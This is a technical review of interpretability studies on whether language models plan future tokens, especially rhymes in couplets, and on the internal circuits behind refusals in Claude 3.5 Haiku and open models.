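In *Future Lens*, an early study of this kind, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much information a single activation in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, contains about the next few tokens. They trained linear probes on 100,000 tokens and tested them on 1,000, all from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. They also transplanted activations between prompts. For example, they inserted the activation from the end of "Madison Square Garden is located in" into an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model then wrote "New York City". Ordinary prompts worked poorly for this, so they trained an artificial ten-token prompt for each layer instead.

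With these learned prompts, Pal and colleagues recovered the token after next just over 48% of the time at best, compared with 20.1% for a word-pair baseline. The linear probes reached about 25% at the same layer. The learned prompts had an advantage because GPT-J's own later layers did the decoding and also received the token in between. Accuracy depended heavily on how predictable the text was, rising from 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30% to 95% where that probability was above 90%. They did not describe these results as planning.

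Language models are trained to predict the next token, yet their activations can also contain information about later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the next token. In *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later too.

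Pre-caching is possible because attention lets later positions use information computed at earlier ones. When the model gets a later token wrong, training therefore also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues blocked that adjustment in what they call *myopic training*, so that each position learned only to predict its own next token. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but training did not teach it to compute information there for later use. The difference in performance between an ordinary model and a myopic one thus measures pre-caching.

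The first test was an artificial task in which it helps to compute values in advance. The correct output was sometimes the sum of a sine function over the ten previous inputs, which is hard to compute all at once but easy if the model has already computed each sine. When the sum was needed 30% of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

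On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. GPT-2 small reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier positions reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept 94% of the reduction in loss from using earlier text. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, but in the Pythia models the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

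Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested the same question on individual features of Gemma-2 2B. For each feature, they measured how much removing it changed the model's later predictions relative to its next one. They also checked which features aligned with linear lookahead maps for up to five tokens ahead. Features that mostly affected later predictions contributed less to these maps than features that affected the next prediction. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

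The result is a correlation across features in one small model on general text, so it doesn't rule out preparation in verse, where one later word matters a great deal. Preparation can also matter more than it did in GPT-2. When Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. Their version of myopic training seems to block somewhat more of the training signal than Wu and colleagues' does, which may explain part of the difference.

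### Properties of whole responses

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, moved from the next few tokens to the entire response. They took the activations that a model computes from the prompt, before it writes anything, and trained probes to predict six properties of the answer:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which animal the model will add to a children's story
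- which option it will choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult multiple-choice question will be correct
- whether it will judge a factual statement correctly

Dong and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen-2 families, and the base version of each. They trained probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, on 60% of the data, used 20% to choose the best layer and probe size, and tested on the remaining 20%.

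In the chat models, predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones, and on the other four properties the probes did clearly better than guessing. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another were less accurate but still beat the baseline. Within a model family, larger models gave better predictions. For the animal and for whether the answer would be correct, accuracy was high at the start of the response, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an overall plan, then more local writing, then growing clarity as the text accumulates.

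A probe could do well on several of these tasks using only information about the question. Hard maths problems take more steps, and obscure medical questions get more wrong answers. A model must represent a problem's difficulty in some form to solve it, and a probe could learn to convert that difficulty into a step count that the model itself never represents. Random guessing is too weak a baseline to rule this out.

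Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, share the worry that a trained probe can add computation of its own, and they avoid predicting labels altogether. They train an auxiliary network to compress a large block of activations into one of a limited number of codes. One code, A, summarises what the model computed while reading the prompt. Another, B, summarises the final-layer activation from which it chooses some later token. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the *mutual information*:

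I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The mutual information between the codes is zero if knowing one does not help predict the other. It is one bit if each side has two equally common codes that always occur in matching pairs. Because the compression discards detail, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare values only within an experiment.

They trained their own small models, with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3, on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models continued sentences from an invented grammar, and the information about later choices in the model's encoding of the prompt fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In the second, the prompt listed the connections of a random network in random order, and the model had to write a path from a start node to a goal. This time the information stayed high along the path. On paths with two intermediate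 nodes, the encoding was more informative about the second node than the first. The models may work backwards from the goal, or there may be less uncertainty about the node next to the goal.

Each network also contained two correct paths and a decoy, which shared no intermediate nodes. For the problems a model solved, the researchers compared how much the prompt's code revealed about the correct path the model did not write and about the decoy. They did this for models trained to predict one token at a time and for models trained to predict several at once.

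| Training | Path | Information on unused path ÷ information on decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | Short | 7.60 | 92% |
| One token at a time | Long | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | Short | 6.29 | 88% |
| Several tokens | Long | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above one, so the models keep some information about a valid answer that they don't give. It is less clear whether they compare the alternatives, since a model that only marked every node with a route to the goal would probably also produce ratios above one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning. Their method removes the risk that a probe computes the information itself, but like a probe it detects only that the information is present.

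### Information that a model does not use

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* raises the main objection to treating such results as evidence of planning. Imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe for the number three places ahead can learn to output 10 whenever it detects a 4. The probe will always be right, although the model needs no representation of 10 until it is about to write it. A baseline given only the current number would match the probe and so show that the probe's accuracy isn't evidence of planning, but for a story or a poem, nobody has a baseline that captures everything predictable from the text so far.

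The second part of the objection, that the model may never use the information, applies to any probe. Rofin and colleagues describe how a model can learn information it doesn't use. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at others where it isn't. They trained a transformer on moves in the board game Othello and found that probes could recover the state of squares that didn't affect the next legal move, though less accurately than the state of squares that did. Much of the training signal for the irrelevant squares came from this sharing of weights.

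*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* also reports a causal test on Dong and colleagues' animal task. The researchers repeated the probing on Llama-3 8B and got similar results, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7 at almost every layer, compared with about 0.25 for guessing among the four animals. They then replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, with those from a second prompt that had led to a different animal. If the information the probe detected there determined the animal, the model should now have written the second one. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model they tested, and usually the original animal did not change.

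The model still had access to the original story at earlier positions, and presumably used it to choose the animal when it reached that word. A plan spread over several positions might also survive the replacement, but the sentences give little sign of one. In "a small, curious fox", the words before "fox" would suit almost any animal.

Dong and colleagues define planning differently, so this result does not refute their claim as they mean it. They say a model plans its response if a probe can predict a global property of that response from the prompt's activations better than a trivial guess. As support, they point out that the first token does not determine these properties, that small probes are enough to predict them, and that the probes also work on new datasets. They leave open whether the information influences the response, and name this as a primary challenge for future work.

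The definition is consistent and suits some purposes. An operator who wants to forecast the length of a response to allocate computing power needs only a good prediction. But the definition also counts the model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 as a planner, and it cannot support a causal claim like the one Lindsey and colleagues made about "rabbit".

### Probing and patching the same models

*Where's the Plan?* applies both tests to rhyming couplets in 14 models from the Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. As a control on ordinary text, the researchers first trained linear probes on 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of English text, and tested them on 200 more. Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer of the three models shown did no better than a baseline built from word frequencies.

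For the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model was given only the first lines and wrote its own second lines. Probes were trained on 1,000 of these couplets to predict the final word of the second line, then tested on the other 200. The held-out test is essential because a probe for Gemma-3 27B has a weight for each combination of 5,376 activation values and 262,208 possible tokens, about 1.4 billion in total, so it could easily memorise 1,000 examples.

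The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes on ordinary text predicted the token eight positions ahead. They also did better than probes at the first word of the new line, although that word is closer to the rhyme. The researchers measured signal as the gap between the line-break and first-word probes, at the layer where it was largest. In Gemma-3, this gap rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the confidence intervals included zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap.

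The researchers then used five pairs of prompts to test whether the models relied on this information. The first lines in each pair differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", which changed the rhyme but barely changed the meaning. They patched activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, one layer and position at a time. For each patch, they sampled 20 completions and counted how many rhymed with "fear".

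In Gemma-3 27B, replacing the activation at the rhyme word worked well in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, at about the same depth where replacing the activation at the line break began to work. At layer 33, the line-break replacement redirected the rhyme in 63% of completions (95% interval: 48% to 78%). The rhyme information seems to move from the word to the line break, where the model then reads it. The rhyme word's loss of influence suggests that the model also uses the line break as its source in ordinary runs, not only when someone replaces the activation there.

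The other 13 models showed no such move. In Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B, changes at the rhyme word redirected the couplet, while changes at the line break had almost no effect. Replacing the line break's activations in every layer at once redirected 67% of completions in Gemma-3 27B and at most 7% in any other model. The 13 models apparently attend back to "fright" whenever they need the rhyme. The probe signal at their line breaks may be a by-product of attention from the line break to the word just before it.

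To find out how the information reaches the line break in Gemma-3 27B, the researchers ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the line break to the rhyme word. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up each attention layer. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five redirected 46% of completions. A stricter test changed only what these five heads took from the rhyme word and redirected 57%, about nine tenths of the 63% redirected by replacing the whole activation. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. All five heads are in layers 28 and 30, just before the line break takes over from the rhyme word as the position that influences the completion.

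These rates come from very few prompts. The 63% is based on 100 completions across five pairs, and success at that layer ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, so the researchers calculated their interval by resampling whole pairs. That interval is probably still too narrow, because resampling is unreliable with so few pairs. A standard t-interval for five values with roughly this spread would run from about 40% to 90%. The result for the attention heads comes from the same five pairs, so a different set of rhymes might involve other heads. The contrast with the other models is much more reliable, because an error of this size could not plausibly turn 1% or 2% into 63%. A larger cross-check with steering also reproduced the pattern in the largest model of each family.

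Gemma-3 27B may store only a rhyme sound at the line break. The test counts any word that rhymes with "fear", so it does not show that the model has chosen a particular word. In the listed examples, both prompts in a pair supply the same opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment could not detect a plan that shapes those words. The result is evidence of forward planning in the broad sense that Maar and colleagues use, but it provides little evidence about backward planning.

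The results can be used to estimate roughly how much a positive probe result should change one's belief about whether a model uses the line break. Here, a model counts as having a clear signal if the interval for its probe gap excludes zero, and as using the line break if patching there redirects the rhyme.

| Probe result at the line break | Model uses the line break | Model does not use it |
|---|---|---|
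| Clear signal | 1 | 5 |
| No clear signal | 0 | 7 |

The six models with a clear signal are the four Gemma-3 models, Qwen-3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B. The table leaves out Qwen-3 14B, which the researchers place in neither group. Only one model uses the line break, which is 8% of the 13 in the table and 17% of the six with a clear signal. A clear signal therefore roughly doubles the probability that a model uses the line break, but inferring planning there from the probes alone would have been wrong for five of the six models.

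Six models are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample, the interval would run from about 3% to 56%, and four of them belong to one family. The rate could also differ for story characters or maths solutions. Still, a positive probe alone, like those of Dong and colleagues, should count as a reason to run an intervention rather than as a finding of planning. Probes remain useful for deciding where to look, since none of the seven models without a clear signal used the line break. The intervention here needed only five pairs of prompts and no further training.

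## Interventions on rhyme across many couplets and models

Patching showed that Gemma-3 27B keeps rhyme information at the line break and uses it there, but the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. Three other projects intervened on rhyme, with prompt sets ranging from a few poems to hundreds of first lines, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models, starting at 1 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model does little planning when it completes a couplet. Jacopin finds that the line break, where Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit", has no effect on the rhyme in two small models. Most of the conflict comes from differences in what the researchers changed and what they counted as planning.

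### Steering 23 models at one token

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma-2, Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Llama-3 families. They used the base and the instruction-tuned version of each model, except for Qwen-3 32B, which has no open base version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night". The researchers used 85 lines from each family to compute steering vectors and the other 20 to test them.

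To steer a model from one rhyme family to another, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations on the two families' lines and multiplied it by 1.5. They added this vector to the residual stream at one layer and one token, then let the model write the second line. The token was either the line break or the *rhyme word*, the last word of the first line. Each model generated 50 completions for each of the 20 test lines, or 1,000 couplets for every switch between families. For each model, the researchers reported the layer and token that worked best.

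In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the correct one. The steered rate was substantially lower only in the models that rhymed worst without steering. Steering at the rhyme word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B, where it was slightly weaker than steering at the rhyme word.

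These experiments changed the rhyme sound and left the choice of word to the model. In a smaller test on one couplet, Maar and colleagues tried to make the second line end in a specific word, "night" or "light". Steering at the line break shifted the probability of the target word by at most about 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge only in larger models.

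An intervention that changes the last word is evidence of forward planning at most. To look for backward planning, Maar and colleagues used *regeneration*, in which the model supplies the last word of the second line again without seeing the first. One of their couplets starts with a line ending in "brick" and continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Without the first line, the model has no reason to rhyme with "brick". If it still tends to complete "enduring every" with "trick", the earlier words in that line make the rhyme more likely.

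Some regenerated words will match the rhyme by luck. To estimate how many, Maar and colleagues counted how often the regenerated words fell into the other rhyme families. Every model matched the rhyme more often than this chance level. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhyme, so steering seems to have changed more than the last word.

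### "A" or "an" in Qwen-3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* begins with a simpler task, in which the model has to choose the right article for a noun it has not yet written. The expected completion of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant", so the model can choose "an" reliably only if it already has some idea of the noun. The researchers tested Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 such descriptions, 105 of which required "an". Claude 4 Sonnet generated the descriptions, and the researchers filtered them by hand and rewrote them where necessary.

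The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The smaller models often produced the right noun when given the right article, so missing vocabulary doesn't fully explain their failures. In a similar task that involved subtraction and a choice between "is" and "are", small models subtracted correctly but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

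In their circuits, features for "accountant" activated other features that promoted "an". Setting the noun features to zero made "an" less likely in cases where the model had succeeded. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had failed, while multiplying random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the noun features must work largely through the features that promote "an".

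This is good evidence of backward planning, because "accountant" does not appear in the prompt and its representation influences the word before it. Maar and colleagues found a similar effect with questions. When they steered from an answer like "an eye" towards "a heart", all 23 models used "an" less and "a" more. But in both experiments, the model prepares only one word ahead.

The ability also varies across languages. In the Spanish version, which requires choosing between "el" and "la", no Qwen-3 model got "la" right more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found few planning features.

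### Couplets in Qwen-3

Qwen-3 32B wrote the first lines of 985 couplets on 43 topics, and the smaller models completed them. The 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rises from about 60% to about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound count as rhymes.

The researchers traced up to 100 successful couplets per model. The larger models showed little sign of planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to an approaching line end made the models attend back to the end of the first line. Rhyme features at that earlier position then activated similar features in the second line, which promoted a rhyming word. Strengthening the features for an approaching line end made models above 0.6 billion parameters produce a rhyme more than two tokens early, which supports this account.

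To change the rhyme, the researchers multiplied the original rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3. They then added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their original strength. In the larger models, about 40% of the new lines rhymed with the other couplet.

Comparing this 40% with the ordinary rhyming rate of 60% makes steering look more successful than it was. The 60% covers all the couplets, but the researchers steered only those the model had already rhymed correctly, where its original success rate was therefore 100%. However, their automatic rule missed some rhyme features, so a more complete intervention might have worked more often.

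Steering also changed the middle of the line. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines diverged from the original earlier than lines that differed only through random sampling. But a strong intervention may change the wording without making it lead up to the new rhyme, so the researchers tested separately whether the new wording did so.

### Two tests of backward planning

The Qwen-3 researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered second line. They kept the first line in the prompt, left the steering on, and counted how often the model completed each second line with the new rhyme. If the steered line led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often after it than after the original line. The rates were about equal, though slightly higher for the steered line in the larger models.

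Maar and colleagues removed the first line and turned off the steering before asking for a last word. Their test therefore measures what the second line contributes by itself, while the Qwen-3 test measures what that line adds when the model already has strong information about the rhyme.

A simple model shows how the two tests can disagree about the same lines. Suppose the second line by itself gives the new rhyme certain odds, and steering multiplies them:

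odds with steering = odds from the line alone × k

The figures below are invented, with k set to 200.

| | Original line | Steered line |
|---|---|---|
| New rhyme, from the line alone | 5% | 20% |
| New rhyme, with steering on | 91% | 98% |

In regeneration, the steered line would make the new rhyme four times as likely. With steering on, the difference is only 7 percentage points. If steering worked on 43% of couplets and failed completely on the rest, the two rates would be about 39% and 42%, close to the published result. The researchers seem to have steered only couplets they had traced, at most 100 per model, so a difference of 3 points would be easy to miss.

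The Qwen-3 result therefore cannot rule out weak backward planning, but it is evidence against a strong version, in which most of the line depends on the new rhyme and the original wording would no longer fit that rhyme.

Regeneration can produce a positive result even if the model hasn't planned the rhyme. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness, and so are the lines that follow them, so a model could complete such a second line with "night" because of its topic. Steering may also carry over some of this topic, because the vector is an average over the lines in a rhyme family and includes whatever they have in common. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by replacing lines in families where too many ended in the same word.

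An experiment with Gemma-2 9B suggests that topic is not the whole explanation. Maar and colleagues steered the model along the difference between a feature that responds to words rhyming with "deep" and one that responds to words rhyming with "night". For a couplet about weeping, 832 of 1,000 completions then rhymed with "night". The endings they print vary in meaning, and include "day and night", "strong and bright" and "with all their might". They did not run regeneration on these lines, so we don't know how strongly the wording alone favours the rhyme.

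These phrases could also reconcile the two studies. Once a model has written "with all their", it is likely to write "might" whether or not it has to rhyme. A model that selects the phrase three words before the end will pass the regeneration test, even if the rhyme did not influence the start of the line.

Qwen-3 occasionally seems to plan a word in advance. In some traced couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". The researchers used such features to steer the models' continuations of children's stories. They counted a continuation as a success if it was coherent, contained the intended word, and had been reworded to lead up to it. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs met all three conditions.

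### Whether steering the rhyme word only edits the prompt

Steering at the first line's rhyme word could change how the second line ends even if the model doesn't plan. A model that looks back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme would still end the second line with "rain" if steering made it process "brick" as "pain". The intervention would be much like typing a different word into the prompt, so the result would not be evidence of planning.

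*Where's the Plan?* also found in its patching experiments that 13 of 14 models depended on the rhyme word rather than the line break, so the objection applies to most of the models. Successfully steering the last word therefore does not distinguish planning from improvisation.

The words leading up to the rhyme provide stronger evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues examined four couplets in Gemma-2 9B at the points where steering changed the wording. After "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model favoured "every trick" and the steered one "sun and rain". They then turned the steering off and gave only two attention heads their activations from the steered run, which recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect on the next word.

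Both heads attend almost only to the rhyme word and the line break. They do so throughout the second line but affect the output only at certain points, usually towards the end. So when the model writes "sun", it already seems to be using the rhyme sound, two words before "rain". It may be looking up that sound in the first line rather than storing a plan, but this is still backward planning over a short distance, because the sound shapes the words that lead to the rhyme.

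Maar and colleagues answered the objection more directly for Gemma-3 27B by preventing every later position from attending to the rhyme word. The model still rhymed and planned well, using what it had stored at the line break. It also did well when they blocked attention only to the line break, and failed only when they blocked both. The line break therefore holds a usable copy of the rhyme information in this model, but the model can also use the rhyme word itself.

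### The line break in small models

Jacopin injected "around" at each token of a four-line poem as part of a larger set of tests on Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma, Jacopin paired each of four poems, cut off just before the final rhyme, with 34 alternative rhyme groups, for a total of 136 pairs.

In 95 of the 136 pairs, or 70%, the probability of the injected word peaked at the last token of the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also found 70% for Haiku, but the match is a coincidence because their figure is the share of injections after which a line ended in the injected word. Jacopin's figure is the share of pairs in which the effect was largest at the last token, even if it was tiny. In most of the other 41 pairs, the effect was too weak to distinguish from noise.

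An effect at the last token before the rhyme does not require planning. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, confirmed that the location has little to do with rhyme. Randomly chosen features also usually promoted their own top words most strongly at that token, though much more weakly than the real rhyme features did.

The original prompts stopped just before the rhyme, which left the model nothing to plan, so in the follow-up Jacopin cut the poems off at the preceding line break and had the models write the whole last line. With one of the Gemma transcoders, injecting "around" at that line break made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends on the original rhyme. None of the four combinations of model and transcoder showed a reliable shift to the new rhyme.

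These features may have been the wrong ones. Lindsey and colleagues found the "rabbit" feature by tracing back from Haiku's output, while Jacopin searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. To avoid this problem, Jacopin also patched Gemma's activations without using any features. This experiment used pairs of poems that were identical up to the line break except for the word that set the rhyme. Jacopin copied the line-break activations in every layer from one poem into the other and sampled 1,260 last lines. The rhyme changed to match the other poem in 11 of them (0.9%), compared with 4 without patching. The experiment could have detected a rate of about 1.4%.

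The line-break activations differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme word, but Gemma didn't use it for the rhyme. Maar and colleagues likewise found no pronounced effect at the line break in small models.

Jacopin's experiments do not settle whether Gemma-2 2B plans by attending to the rhyme word. Patching the line break leaves the rhyme word itself unchanged, so the model can still attend to it at any point in the last line. Jacopin therefore describes the result as a failure to recover Haiku's mechanism in small models, not as a refutation of it.

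### Six methods that failed on Gemma-2 2B

Before turning to rhyme features, Jacopin tried six other ways to change Gemma's rhymes, and none made the target word the model's top prediction. Four injected transcoder features chosen in different ways. The fifth used differences between average activations, much like the vectors of Maar and colleagues, and failed in all 2,520 trials. The sixth was activation patching, which made the natural rhyme much less likely but did not produce the intended one. An average-difference vector for countries did change "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%, so the code was not obviously at fault.

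The first version of the paper concluded that planning was invisible to methods that work without transcoder features. The July 2026 revision limits the claim to the six methods tested. Maar and colleagues succeeded with average differences in every model they tried, but they asked for something different:

| | Jacopin's failed attempts | Maar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A four-line poem, up to the last rhyme | The first line of a couplet |
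| Position | The last token before the rhyme | The rhyme word or the line break |
| Success | One target word becomes the top prediction | The line ends in any word from the new rhyme family |
| Model version | Base | Base and instruction-tuned |

The position of the intervention is probably the most important difference. At the last token before the rhyme, the model can still attend to the original rhyme word earlier in the poem. Steering at that earlier word changes the information the model gets from it, while changing activations at the last token leaves that information intact.

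The results also depend on how success is measured. Jacopin estimates that a target word typically started about 25 logits behind the natural one, so an intervention could greatly raise the target's probability without making it the top prediction. If success required the target to be the top prediction, some of the later feature injections would also have failed, even though they raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to nearly 50%.

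Jacopin's successful feature injections covered every token, including the rhyme word, and had no effect at that word either. The layer may explain this. The "around" feature acts from layer 22 of Gemma's 26, which leaves few layers in which attention can carry the change forward. Maar and colleagues usually got their best results at the rhyme word in lower layers.

The models also differ in how well they rhyme. In Jacopin's tests, the base version of Gemma-2 2B never rhymed when given a single line but rhymed 78% of the time after an example couplet. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhyme better than base models and respond to steering more consistently.

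A later comparison by Jacopin was inconclusive. Steering at a fixed depth, about four fifths of the way through each model, cut the rate of rhymes from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B but raised it by 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 2B. Maar and colleagues instead chose the best layer for each model and counted how often the new rhyme appeared. Jacopin also found that the steering vectors differed about tenfold in length between models, so multiplying them all by 1.5 produces interventions of very different strengths, which comparisons between model families should take into account.

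### Which models plan, and where

The table combines the results of the steering and patching experiments. Each percentage is the share of completions that switched to another rhyme after patching in every layer.

| Model | Does the line break matter? | Does the rhyme word matter? | Is there backward planning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Not tested by changing its sound | Yes, in the traced couplet |
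| Gemma-3 27B | Yes, 67% | Yes, 85% | Yes, by regeneration |
| Gemma-2 9B | Yes, by steering | Yes, by steering | Yes, by regeneration |
| Qwen-3 14B | No, 7% | Yes, 63% | Above chance by regeneration, but little with steering left on |
| Llama-3.1 70B | No, 2% | Yes, 75% | Not tested |
| Gemma-2 2B | No, 1% | Yes, by steering | Above chance by regeneration, but none found in the carrot couplet |
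| Llama 3.2 1B | No, 2% | Yes, 59% | Not tested |

Some other language models therefore use the line break as Haiku does, but this is not typical. Size alone does not explain which models use it, since Gemma-2 9B does and the larger Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 70B do not. Both open models that use it come from Google's Gemma families, so the cause may be something in their architecture or training.

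The idea that a coming rhyme influences earlier words has wider support. The claim that all 23 models plan backward is reasonable if backward planning means any such influence, although the topic of the lines may account for some of the effect. There is little evidence outside Haiku that models choose an ending before starting a line and write the whole line towards it. The clearest cases in other models involve an article before a noun or a short phrase before a rhyme.

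Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku represents individual candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break. This is the most specific part of their account and the least widely confirmed. The open models mostly seem to represent the sound of the rhyme rather than individual words, and the attempt to steer towards "night" or "light" succeeded only partly, even in Gemma-3 27B.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the larger and newer Claude Opus 4.6 as planning "rabbit", but that evidence comes from the same carrot couplet. Testing Opus on a thousand first lines, with regeneration as well as steering, would show much more clearly whether planning for specific words becomes common in larger models or remains limited to a few couplets.

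## Refusal in one traced request and over many requests

In the traced request for an advertisement, neither "bleach" nor "ammonia" signals harm by itself, so Claude 3.5 Haiku has to infer the danger from the combination. Many requests in population studies of refusal are simpler because they are openly harmful.

### From a specific danger to a refusal

Haiku's refusals usually begin "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word, "I". The graph therefore covers the decision to start a refusal but not the explanation that follows. To test the graph, they ablated key groups of features in Haiku itself and recorded the reply.

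The researchers also estimated how strongly each feature tends to affect every other one across prompts, which they could do because a transcoder's weights are the same for every text. Working backwards from a feature for harmful requests, they found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in the context of hacking. These features are active mostly in ordinary text, but also in conversations with an assistant. They also worked forwards from the harmful-request feature and found refusal features in deeper layers. The general order is therefore specific harm, then harmful request, then refusal.

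Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate harms in pretraining, and that later training connects these to general "harmful request" features and then to refusal. In support, they report that transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. This is weak evidence, because a transcoder trained on few examples of refusal is unlikely to develop features for it, whatever the model itself contains.

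Better evidence comes from OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2 whose training stages are public. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed the model through its training. The directions that separate moral from neutral text had almost reached their pretrained form by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. By contrast, the finished model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the corresponding direction in the pretrained model, about twice what would be expected for unrelated directions. In OLMo, at least, refusal seems to come largely from later training. But the moral directions are much broader than Haiku's features for specific harms, so this supports only part of the hypothesis.

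### Two hundred harmful requests

Lindsey and colleagues then built graphs for 200 varied prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests, and averaged each feature's influence over the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused, and these features had strong general connections to one another. They fell into several loose groups by meaning, based on what they write to the residual stream. The researchers conclude that refusal in Haiku is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

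This extension makes it much less likely that the bleach and ammonia graph reflects a peculiarity of one prompt. But it does not show how common the mechanism is, because a high average could come from all 200 prompts or from a strong influence on only some of them. Measuring influence in a graph is also not a substitute for an intervention.

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) combines graphs for 20 responses by small open models to people disclosing suicidal thoughts. It describes the result as a record of which concepts recur, not of causal mechanisms. One of the three models had no transcoders, so the study analysed its responses with a different model from the same company.

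### Refusing because the model does not know

Haiku also declines to answer when it lacks the information. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it responds that it is sorry but has no record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names increase their activity.

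When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball". The researchers tested this by strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

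The same circuit may explain some invented answers. Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. It had apparently recognised his name but lacked the information to answer correctly.

Contrary to expectation, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make Haiku refuse, and many of the other interventions had to be very strong to change anything. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

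Haiku's safety circuit produces a refusal only when there is some sign of harm, while its circuit for refusing from ignorance does so unless there is a sign that it can answer. Both kinds of refusal can begin with the same apology, so a study that detects refusals by their opening words would count them together. The studies of the refusal direction mostly use harmful requests, so extending their results to questions about unknown people would require further evidence.

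### One direction in 13 models

The evidence on refusal from many requests is older than the trace of a single request. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models. The models have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Each direction is the difference between a model's average activations on 128 harmful requests and its average activations on 128 harmless ones.

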